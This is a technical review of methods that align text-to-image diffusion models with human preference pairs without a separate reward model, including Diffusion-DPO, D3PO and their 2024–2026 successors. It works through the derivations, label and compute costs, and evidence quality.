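# Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models to Human Preferences Without a Learned Reward Model: Feasibility and Sample Efficiency

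## The problem and what counts as doing without a reward model

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by removing noise from a random starting pattern in many small steps. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of captioned images, then often tune it to produce images people like. They usually do this by collecting people's comparisons of images, training a separate network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then training the image model to score well on the reward model. Since late 2023, a family of methods has dropped the reward model and trained the image model on the comparisons themselves. Researchers use "without a reward model" for several different practices, and whether this works and how many human judgements it takes depend a good deal on which practice they mean.

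### How a diffusion model makes an image

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the procedure that most later work builds on. Training begins by spoiling pictures. Take an image $x_0$, pick a step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$, and mix in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ (random values from a bell curve):

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

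The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so $x_1$ looks like the original and $x_T$ like static. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the spoiled image and the step number and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$$

Generation reverses the noising process. The sampler starts from pure noise, runs the network to estimate the noise, subtracts a fraction of that estimate, adds a little new noise, and repeats. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with broad layout appearing first and fine detail last. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains why a single large step would produce a blurry image. The best guess from a heavily noised image is the average of all the clean images that could underlie it.

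*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) compresses each image into a smaller representation, called a latent, does all the noising and denoising there, and decodes once at the end. A text encoder turns the prompt into a set of vectors, and cross-attention layers in the network mix these vectors into the image representation. The loss stays the same except that the network also takes the prompt $c$ as input.

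Most systems strengthen the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance. Training omits the prompt from a share of the examples, typically 10%, so the same network learns to denoise with and without text. At generation time, the sampler combines the two estimates as $\omega\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) + (1-\omega)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$. With $\omega$ above 1, images follow the prompt more closely but usually lose some variety.

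### Why captioned images are not enough

This loss doesn't measure how good a picture is. The network learns to restore all the training images, and a badly framed snapshot with a careless caption counts as much as a fine photograph. Fitting the data more closely doesn't necessarily make the generated images look better either. Ho and colleagues found that more than half of the bits their best model needed to losslessly encode a small image described differences nobody can see.

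Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) add in *ImageReward* that the training data is noisy and does not resemble the prompts users type. They list the resulting failures: wrong object counts and attributes, distorted or duplicated limbs, styles most people dislike, and harmful content. They doubt that better architectures and more pre-training data alone would fix these. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) report similar problems in *DPOK* with colours, counts and scenes that combine several objects.

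Guidance pushes the output towards images that the training data associate with the prompt. If those images show hands with six fingers, the output will too. The model still has no information about which of two results a person would prefer.

### From a pair of images to a reward

The usual carrier of that information is the preference pair: two images for the same prompt, with a label saying which one is preferred. To turn such labels into a score, researchers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each image $x$ a score $r(c,x)$ for the prompt $c$ and sets the chance that image A beats image B at

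$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(c,A) - r(c,B))}} = \sigma\big(r(c,A) - r(c,B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 1/1.368$, or about 0.73, so people should prefer A 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 0 gives a coin toss. Scores of 12 and 11 would give 73% again, since only the difference matters.

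If each person has a 73% chance of preferring one image to another, two people judging the pair independently will agree only about 61% of the time ($0.73^2 + 0.27^2$). This is close to the 65.3% agreement that Xu and colleagues measured among their annotators. Human labels are noisy, which is most of the reason why the number of labels matters. The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes one scale for everybody, so if half the public loves a style and the other half hates it, the formula can represent that only as indifference.

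Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the formula in its first stage. A reward model $r_\psi$, which is a separate network, trains on pairs of a winner $x_w$ and a loser $x_l$ with the loss

$$L(\psi) = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\psi(c,x_w) - r_\psi(c,x_l)\big)$$

The loss pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down. The size of the push is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct ordering. For a score gap of 1, the push is 0.27 if the model orders the pair correctly and 0.73 if it doesn't.

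In the second stage the reward model stays fixed and the image model $\pi_\theta$ trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\psi(c,x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The first term rewards images that score well. The second penalizes the model for moving away from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty. According to Lai and colleagues, a small $\beta$ lets the model optimize the score more freely, with less diversity and less stable training, while a large $\beta$ keeps it close to the reference and limits the gain.

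Fan and colleagues apply this to a diffusion model by treating denoising as a series of decisions, with zero reward until the last step, when the finished image gets its score. The current model generates a batch of images, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the denoising steps behind high-scoring images more likely. The KL term is hard to compute because too many noise paths can end in the same image to add up their probabilities. They therefore penalise the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, which is never smaller than the original term. They keep a KL penalty because a model trained on the reward alone may overfit to it and lose some of its original ability.

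### Three costs

No person looks at an image during that second stage. Fan and colleagues used ImageReward, a reward model that Xu and colleagues had already built, which can score any number of new images without new human labels. Claims that a method is "efficient" or "low-cost" often don't distinguish between human labels, images generated, and computing time, though a method can reduce one while increasing another.

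Collecting human labels is the slow part. Trained staff spent two months annotating the ImageReward dataset, with inspectors double-checking each item, and produced 136,892 pairs for 8,878 prompts. Annotators ranked between four and nine images per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields up to 36 pairs, so the average of about 15 pairs per prompt does not represent 15 separate decisions. Collecting pairs one at a time gives less data per label, but the labels are more independent.

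Rombach and colleagues report that an earlier pixel-based model takes about five days to generate 50,000 samples on one A100 GPU, or about nine seconds each. Latent models and newer hardware have reduced this time, but a method that uses online data (images the model generates during training, judged as training goes on) still has to spend time generating every image. A method that uses offline data, collected beforehand, generates no images during training.

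The model updates also require computing resources. In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) calculated that a direct update through a whole denoising path, usually 20 to 50 latents, would take more than 100 gigabytes of graphics memory. Their method, D3PO, avoids this by updating one step at a time.

Sample efficiency here means only how much a method improves from a given number of human labels. By that measure, removing the reward model could make a method less efficient. A reward model is trained on one set of labels and can then score new images indefinitely, whereas a direct method that uses judgements on new images needs more human labels each time.

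### Why avoid a reward model at all

Yang and colleagues avoid a reward model mainly because building one takes a large dataset, a suitable architecture and a lot of manual tuning. This argument is now somewhat weaker when the goal is to match general taste, since anyone can download a reward model that others have trained. Building a new one can also take less data. When Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward on about 1,000 prompts instead of 8,000, its accuracy at predicting human choices fell from 65.1% to 63.1%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost about a seventh of its advantage over guessing.

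The argument is stronger for tasks where no reward model exists, and the standard example is generating hands. Training a reward model to detect malformed hands would mean collecting many deformed and well-formed images from identical prompts before tuning could begin. Yang and colleagues found no reliable automatic way to judge hands in 2023 and used human feedback directly.

The remaining reason is that a reward model only approximates human preference, and hard optimisation exploits its flaws. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines this failure, reward hacking, as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse or see unwanted visual patterns in them. *GARDO* (2025) mentions extreme saturation and visual noise as typical exploits. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) tracked a long training run in which the training reward and a held-out score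 first rose together, then the held-out score stalled or fell. The model had begun to add people the prompts did not mention and to drift towards an anime style whenever the prompt left the style open. The held-out score was PickScore, itself a trained network, so the run does not directly show what people would have thought. Early stopping and the KL penalty reduce the problem, but *PAST* (2026), which offers its own remedy, describes it as unresolved.

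Dropping the reward model does not necessarily remove preference bias. Human comparisons reflect the tastes and blind spots of the people who made them, and a generator can learn these directly. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) makes this point about Diffusion-DPO, the best-known direct method, which saves a training stage but does not reduce the bias. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) adds that preference datasets record human judgement only sparsely. A direct method has no separate network to generalize from the recorded judgements, so the generator has to do it.

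### A four-way test for the claim

Researchers disagree on how to classify these methods. *Seeing Through Preferences* calls Diffusion-DPO and related methods "reward-free", while *GARDO* lists direct preference optimisation (DPO), the approach behind them, among the ways of fine-tuning a model with reward signals. Both descriptions are defensible. DPO trains the generator on preference pairs with a classification loss and uses no separate reward model, but the trained generator still contains an implicit reward, a score computed from how far its probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that D3PO works as if it had the optimal reward model.

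It is more useful to ask where, if anywhere, a study uses a learned scorer, which here means any network trained on human judgements to grade images, whether it is called a reward model or an evaluation metric. A study can use one in three places, or not at all.

| Where the learned scorer enters | What happens | What is left of "no reward model" |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The image model optimises the scorer's output, as in Fan and colleagues | Nothing |
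| Selecting or labelling data | The scorer picks the pairs or names the winners, and a direct method trains on the result | The loss contains no reward model, but some or all of the human judgement arrives second-hand |
| Grading results | People label the training data, and the scorer measures the improvement | Training is free of a reward model; the evidence of success is not |
| Nowhere | People label the data and people judge the results | The claim holds in full |

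A single paper can belong in several rows. In some of their experiments, Yang and colleagues chose the winner of each pair of images using computed objectives, including compressibility and aesthetic quality. Compressibility is measured by file size, so it involves neither a learned scorer nor human preference. Aesthetic quality is scored by a trained predictor, which puts that experiment in the second row despite the paper's title. Their work on malformed hands used human feedback and belongs in the last row.

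A scorer that labels the data (second row) changes what the model learns. It also makes a small count of new human labels misleading, because the scorer was itself trained on many thousands. A scorer used only for grading (third row) doesn't affect the model, but it weakens any conclusions about it. The problem is worst when the same scorer picks the pairs and then measures the gain, because a higher score may show only that the model has come to agree with the scorer.

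### The base models

Three generators recur in this literature. RunwayML posted the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face on 20 October 2022 (*stable-diffusion-v1-5*, 2022). Stability AI released SDXL, a larger successor, in July 2023. SiliconANGLE (2024) dates the release of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 22 October 2024, and Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* dates the smaller Medium version to 29 October.

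If the four-way test were applied to the base models, nearly every method would count as using a learned scorer. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* lists 595,000 steps of fine-tuning on "laion-aesthetics v2 5+", a set of images that an aesthetic predictor had rated 5 or higher. A learned scorer had therefore shaped the model before any preference tuning began. The test distinguishes between methods only when it is applied to the tuning stage.

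Many published results use the two older models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. This makes the results easy to compare with one another but harder to apply to current models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is four years old and makes many mistakes that a few human labels can correct, so gains on it may shrink on a newer model that no longer makes those mistakes.

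## How pairwise choices can train a diffusion model directly

RLHF trains a reward model, then looks for the generator that scores best on it without straying far from the reference model. This optimization problem has an exact theoretical solution, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) showed, for language models, that the solution makes a separate reward model unnecessary. The same algebra applies to images, but it requires the probability of a finished image, which a diffusion model has no practical way to compute. Two groups published workarounds in late 2023, Diffusion-DPO and D3PO, and most later methods fix a weakness in one of them.

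### From the KL penalty to a classification loss

Take one prompt $c$ and pretend that every possible image $x$ already has a known reward $r(c,x)$. Writing out the KL divergence turns the RLHF objective into

$$\max_\pi \sum_x \pi(x\mid c)\left[r(c,x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum and lets the reward move inside the logarithm:

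$$\min_\pi \sum_x \pi(x\mid c)\,\log\frac{\pi(x\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the values in the denominator don't add up to 1. Their sum is $Z(c)=\sum_x \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}$, the normalising term. Dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(x\mid c)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}}{Z(c)}$$

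The expression to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)-\log Z(c)$. The generator does not affect $Z(c)$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best possible generator is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with good images made more likely and bad ones less likely.

Suppose the reference model produces only two images, each half the time, with rewards of 1 and 0. If $\beta$ is 1, the two weights are $0.5\times e \approx 1.36$ and $0.5$, so $Z$ is 1.86 and the best generator produces the better image 73% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it does so more than 99.99% of the time.

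The useful move is to run the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(c,x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

In the example, the better image's probability rose from 50% to 73%, which contributes $\log(0.73/0.5)=0.38$. Adding $\log 1.86 = 0.62$ recovers its reward of 1. Nobody can compute $Z(c)$ for a real generator, because it sums over every image the model could make. But $Z(c)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both images in a preference pair. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so $\beta\log Z(c)$ cancels.

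What is left predicts human choices from two generators and nothing else. Putting the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown optimum and fitting it to the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_w\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_l\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}\right)$$

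This is the loss used to train a reward model, except that the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(c,x)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(x\mid c)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\big)$, replaces the separate network's score. As with a reward model, the gradient gives the most weight to pairs that are currently ranked in the wrong order.

The equivalence with RLHF holds only if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and, as *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out, the generator can represent any distribution. Even then, the result applies only to the optimum. It doesn't establish how many comparisons either method needs to get near that optimum, or whether both fail in the same way when there are few comparisons.

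### Why a picture has no computable probability

The DPO loss needs $\pi_\theta(x\mid c)$, the probability that the model produces exactly the output $x$ given the prompt $c$. This is easy to compute for a language model, which generates text one word fragment at a time and assigns each fragment a probability. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text.

A diffusion model can reach the same picture along countless noise paths, and the picture's probability is the total over all of them:

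$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\int p_\theta(x_0,x_1,\dots,x_T\mid c)\;dx_1\cdots dx_T$$

*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) identifies this sum over denoising paths as the obstacle to using DPO unmodified. A single path is much easier to handle because its probability is a product of one-step probabilities $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$, each a Gaussian centred on the network's estimate of the next latent. Both methods of late 2023 therefore apply DPO's comparison to paths instead of outputs, but they get the paths from different sources.

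### Diffusion-DPO: a reward for the whole path

Bram Wallace and colleagues gave the reward to the complete denoising path, and defined an image's reward as the average over the paths that could have produced it. They also moved the KL penalty from images to paths, which, like the stepwise penalty of Fan and colleagues, can only make it stricter. The DPO algebra then goes through as before. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InPO*, write the resulting loss as

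$$-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{paths}}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{0:T}\mid c)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{0:T}\mid c)}\right]\right)$$

where $x_{0:T}$ stands for a whole path, and the inner average runs over the paths by which the model could have reached each image.

The average sits inside the logarithm, so an exact calculation would need all $T$ steps of many paths for each update. The log-ratio of a path is a sum of $T$ one-step log-ratios, which equals $T$ times their average. Since $-\log\sigma$ is convex, the loss of an average is never larger than the average of the losses, by Jensen's inequality. Moving the average over steps outside the logarithm therefore gives an upper bound on the loss, which training can lower by sampling one random step at a time. *Rethinking Preference Alignment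 for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) presents the same reduction.

The other obstacle is that nobody knows which denoising paths lead to a given image. Images in a dataset come with no record of their denoising, and a different generator may have made them. Wallace and colleagues replace the unknown reverse path with the forward noising process, which only requires adding noise to the image. This substitution would be exact if the model's denoising perfectly reversed the noising.

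After it, every distribution in the formula is a Gaussian, and the one-step distributions of the two models have the same spread. The log-ratios collapse into squared distances, which are the noise-prediction errors from ordinary diffusion training. Write $D$ for the trained model's error on an image minus the reference model's error on it:

$$D_\theta(x_t)=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

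The Diffusion-DPO loss is then

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\lambda(t)\,\big[D_\theta(x^w_t)-D_\theta(x^l_t)\big]\Big)$$

with a weighting $\lambda(t)$ that is constant in practice. The implicit reward of an image has become, approximately, how much better the trained model removes noise from it than the reference model does.

Each update takes a labelled pair of images, picks a random diffusion step, adds noise to both images, and has both models predict the noise in each. This requires four predictions but no image generation, so the method can use comparisons collected years ago with a different generator.

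Suppose the winner gives an error of 0.1000 for the trained model and 0.1002 for the reference, and the loser gives 0.1005 and 0.1003.

- The winner's $D$ is $0.1000-0.1002=-0.0002$.
- The loser's $D$ is $0.1005-0.1003=+0.0002$.
- The difference is $-0.0004$. With a total multiplier $\beta T\lambda$ of 5,000, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is $+2.0$.
- The model therefore gives the human's choice a probability of $\sigma(2.0)=0.88$, and the loss is $-\log 0.88=0.127$.

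At the start of training the two models are identical, so every difference is zero and each pair has a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693. Changes of 0.2% in the prediction errors were enough to raise this pair's probability from 0.5 to nearly 1. The multiplier has to be that large because the differences are so small. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) mention 2,500 as a typical total in *Linear-DPO*. Jiang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 3,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5,000 for SDXL, apparently with $T$ already included.

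The loss also has a weakness. Suppose the trained model's errors rise to 0.1004 on the winner and 0.1009 on the loser, with the reference errors unchanged. The differences are now $+0.0002$ and $+0.0006$, so the gap is again $-0.0004$ and the loss is again 0.127. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it is no higher even though the model has become worse at denoising both images, including the one people liked.

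Lowering an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the original loss falls. Fresh random noise is also a poor substitute for the path the model would have taken, particularly for images it would rarely produce. Lu and colleagues call this substitution a rough approximation, and their method replaces it.

### D3PO: a chain of decisions

Yang and colleagues' method, D3PO, uses the path the model actually took when denoising. It treats denoising as a chain of decisions, as Fan and colleagues had done for reinforcement learning. The state at each step consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy latent, and the decision is the next, slightly cleaner latent. Because the model generates the images itself, all these latents are recorded, and the probability of each decision can be computed exactly from the network's output. D3PO therefore needs neither Jensen's inequality nor the forward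 noising process.

D3PO avoids the memory cost of updating through a complete path. Each latent would take about 6 gigabytes even with LoRA, a technique that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the full weights alone, so D3PO gives every step its own loss:

$$L_t=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}\right)$$

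The procedure draws a prompt and one starting noise pattern, then generates two images from them in 20 steps. A person picks the better image, and the procedure applies this loss at all 20 steps.

People compare only the finished images because they can't judge half-denoised latents by eye. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that every step toward the winning image was better than the corresponding step toward the losing one. They compare this with game-playing programs that credit every move of a won game. The assumption is plainly false for many individual steps. An image may win because of a face that took shape late, yet the loss will also reinforce the model's early choices about the background. Over many pairs this undeserved credit should roughly cancel, since an irrelevant early choice appears in winning images about as often as in losing ones. But it adds noise to the training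 signal, and averaging out that noise takes more comparisons.

Yang and colleagues also write that using all the steps multiplies the use of the data by the number of steps. But a count of human labels should still treat each choice between two images as one judgement, however many loss terms it contributes to.

D3PO needs recorded denoising paths, so it relies on online data, meaning that people have to judge new images while the model trains. Yang and colleagues did this in their experiments on malformed hands and unsafe images. Diffusion-DPO has a similar formula but can reuse any labeled pair of images, so it doesn't need new human judgments during training.

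### The gap in D3PO's proof

Yang and colleagues present D3PO as equivalent to learning the optimal reward model and then training on it. The argument uses the action value $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the total reward to expect after taking decision $a$ in state $s$ and deciding as well as possible from then on. They state that the best generator under a KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

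This is the DPO solution without its normalising term. In the two-image example, the formula would give "probabilities" of 1.36 and 0.5. The proof in the paper's appendix derives the formula by treating its right-hand side as a probability distribution and noting that a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are identical. But the right-hand side generally doesn't sum to 1, so no generator can match it exactly.

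The repair is to divide by $Z(s)$, which makes the action value

$$Q^*(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s)$$

In ordinary DPO, the $\beta\log Z$ term cancels because both outputs answer the same prompt. In D3PO, the term depends on the state, which includes the current latent. Both paths start from the same noise, so the terms cancel at the first step. From the second step on, the latents differ, and $\beta\log Z(s^w)-\beta\log Z(s^l)$ should stay in the comparison. The loss omits this difference, so with 20 steps the derivation covers only the first.

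The missing term, $\beta\log Z(s)$, measures how good an image the model is likely to produce from state $s$. Suppose that halfway through, the winning path already shows a normal hand and the losing path a hand with six fingers. Almost any next step from the winning path's latent will lead to the better picture. The complete formula would attribute the difference to the states, but D3PO's loss attributes it to the latest step and makes the winning path's step more likely, even if that step was ordinary.

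The argument also replaces the actual reward of a path with its expected value and bounds the resulting error in the predicted preference. This bound is informative only if rewards barely vary. Suppose the action values lie between 0 and 2 and the reward of a path has a variance of 1. At 90% confidence, the bound then limits the difference between two probabilities to less than 8, although it can never exceed 1 anyway. With a variance of 0.01, the bound is about 0.05.

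The claim that D3PO does what an optimal reward model would do holds, strictly, only at the first step. D3PO may still work, since a rule that rewards every step of a preferred path can work without a theorem to justify it, and its experimental results don't depend on the claim.

### Repairs of 2024 and 2025

Both original methods need pairs, but most casual feedback, such as a thumbs-up or a deleted picture, concerns a single image. Diffusion-KTO, from *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), learns from such good/bad marks. Because a single image has no partner, the method compares the image's implicit reward with a reference point. According to a restatement in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026), a paper on robot control, this reference point approximates the KL divergence between the trained model and the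 reference model. A sigmoid function then turns the difference between the reward and the reference point into a utility, which levels off when the reward is far above or below that point. A training batch can consist entirely of good images or entirely of bad ones.

Human judges preferred the Diffusion-KTO version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the original in 75% of comparisons and to the Diffusion-DPO version in 69%. Labels on single images can evidently carry as much usable information as pairwise choices. The result is weaker evidence about how many labels are needed, because it doesn't show how either method performs with fewer of them.

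Step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO) avoids D3PO's assumption that every step of a winning path was better. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences* (2024) describes how SPO generates several candidates for the next latent from the same current latent, has a network pick the best and the worst, and trains on those two with a revised DPO loss. Because both candidates come from the same latent, the normalising term cancels at every step, which fixes the gap in D3PO's derivation.

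SPO needs a reward model because people can't judge half-denoised latents. It trains a "step-aware preference model" that starts from PickScore, a published scorer trained on human choices, and learns from human-labelled pairs with the same noise added to both images. By the four-way test, SPO therefore uses a learned scorer to label its data. Jiang and colleagues compared SPO's version of SDXL with the original on prompts from the Pick-a-Pic test set and found mixed results. SPO's images scored higher on PickScore 89.4% of the time, though SPO's own preference model is derived from PickScore. They scored higher 96.0% of the time on HPSv3, another scorer trained on human choices, but only 33.3% of the time on CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches its prompt. SPO therefore seems to have made images less faithful to the text on most prompts.

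InPO, by Lu and colleagues, replaces the random noise in Diffusion-DPO with noise estimated from the image. It uses DDIM, a sampler that adds no randomness and can therefore run backwards. Ten backward steps from a finished image estimate the noisy latents from which the model would have generated it. The loss has the same form as Diffusion-DPO's, but the network's prediction target changes to match these latents.

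InPO trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 400 updates and 57.6 GPU-hours, compared with 204.8 GPU-hours for Diffusion-DPO. Its images scored higher on most automatic metrics, and the 16 people in a user study also preferred them. Part of its lead on Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes from Lu and colleagues first fine-tuning the model on the preferred images. Without this step, the median PickScore was 21.76, compared with 21.89 for the full method and 21.27 for Diffusion-DPO, so inversion accounts for most of the lead. InPO mainly saves computing time, since 400 updates at 1,024 pairs each still go through about 410,000 human comparisons.

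### The corrections of 2026

Li and colleagues examined how strongly each pair affects the model's update in Diffusion-DPO. Each pair's weight is $\bar\beta\,\sigma\big(\bar\beta\,[D_\theta(x^w_t)-D_\theta(x^l_t)]\big)$, where $\bar\beta$ is the total multiplier. In the pair worked above, the sigmoid equals 0.12. Doubling the gap in errors to $-0.0008$ lowers it to 0.018, while reversing the sign of the original gap raises it to 0.88. Tiny changes in error can therefore move a pair from nearly full weight to almost none. Li and colleagues argue that this suits language models, which only need to separate good text from bad, but stops an image model's training before it has refined the details. The multiplier outside the sigmoid also inflates every update, which forces developers to use learning rates as low as $10^{-8}$.

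Linear-DPO removes the outer multiplier and replaces the sigmoid with a linear function, $0.2\,\bar\beta[\cdot]+0.5$, clipped between a small floor and 1. A floor of 0.01 worked best. The method also moves the reference model slowly toward the trained one. Each update sets the reference weights to 99.5% of their current values plus 0.5% of the trained model's. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Pick-a-Pic prompts, Linear-DPO had an average PickScore of 0.2177, compared with 0.2119 for Diffusion-DPO (many papers multiply these scores by 100).

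The paper's explanation for Linear-DPO's score is less convincing than the score itself. For a pair that the model already orders correctly, the straight line pushes less hard than the sigmoid over most of the relevant range, from about $-1.8$ to $-4.6$ on the scale where the worked pair sits at $-2$. It pushes harder only outside that interval. Much of the gain may come from the moving reference, which keeps resetting the gaps towards zero, and the larger learning rate. Fine-tuning on the winning images alone reached 0.2137, nearly a third of the way from Diffusion-DPO to Linear-DPO. All these results come from automatic scorers. The paper is also useful in practice because it derives the loss for flow-matching models as well, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. These newer models learn a direction of travel from noise to image, whereas older models predict noise.

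Overfitting is the concern of Jiang and colleagues. In a toy experiment with points on a plane, they found that Diffusion-DPO drifts from the ideal distribution and, with long training, collapses onto a few clusters. Their remedy is to train only briefly and amplify the result when generating. At each denoising step the sampler combines the predictions of the two models in the manner of classifier-free guidance:

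$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The DPO derivation explains why this makes sense. If the trained model were the exact optimum for a KL penalty $\beta$, raising the ratio between its probabilities and the reference model's to the power $w$ would give the optimum for a penalty of $\beta/w$. The user can therefore set the strength of the penalty after training by choosing $w$. This is only approximately true for a diffusion model, because combining predictions at each step is not quite the same as combining the final distributions. Scores fall once $w$ exceeds about 6.

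A variant replaces the DPO loss with the ordinary diffusion loss, fine-tuning one copy of the model on winners and another on losers. It then adds the difference between their predictions to the base model's prediction. Averaged over six automatic scorers and two sets of prompts, the two-copy variant beat the original SDXL 70.8% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the guided model and 65.2% for Diffusion-DPO. Guidance doubles generation time unless a further round of training compresses the result into one network. Training the two copies doesn't use information about which loser was paired with which winner, so the variant's result raises the question of how much the pairing contributes.

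A single label per pair also doesn't show what the person liked. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToPO*, give the example of a robot with the number 42 on its chest. One image may win because the number is legible, yet Diffusion-DPO spreads the credit evenly over the whole picture and every denoising step. ToPO adds the same noise to both images and has the frozen reference model predict it. Differences in the model's errors show where the images differ in ways that affect its predictions. ToPO gives extra weight to differences that concern the prompt, using the reference model's cross-attention layers, which link words of the prompt to regions of the image. The weights affect only where in the image and at which denoising steps the update applies; its direction still comes from the human label. ToPO needs no scorer or additional annotation.

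In a blind study with 16 participants and 300 prompts, people preferred ToPO's SDXL images to Diffusion-DPO's in 63.3% of comparisons. People both labelled the training data and judged the results, so this result fully passes the four-way test. The two models' average PickScores were almost identical, at 22.27 and 22.26, which shows that an automatic scorer can miss a difference people see. The evidence for ToPO's weighting mechanism is weaker. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, randomly shuffled weights still kept about half of the PickScore gain over uniform weights, although ImageReward fell below its value for uniform weights. Each setting was run only once.

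*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) supplements human labels with labels from a vision-language model, a language model that can also read images. These machine labels cost almost nothing, but they differ from human preferences in systematic ways. The model used in the paper, Qwen2.5-VL, tends to underrate photorealism. The method trains on machine labels for all pairs. For pairs that also have a human label, it adds the loss under the human label and subtracts the loss under the machine label. If the two labels agree, this correction is zero. If they disagree, the human label counts several times over to account for similar machine errors on pairs without human labels. On average, the total equals the loss from using human labels on every pair, however bad the machine labels are, but bad labels make individual corrections larger and noisier.

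With 1,250 human labels and 3,750 corrected machine labels, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached a PickScore of 21.91. The human labels alone gave 21.76, and adding the machine labels uncorrected lowered this slightly to 21.71. Using 5,000 human labels gave 21.88. PickScore was also used to select the 5,000 pairs, which were the highest-ranked in a much larger dataset, so the result also depends on many thousands of earlier human judgements. Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly chosen pairs and still found an advantage over uncorrected mixing.

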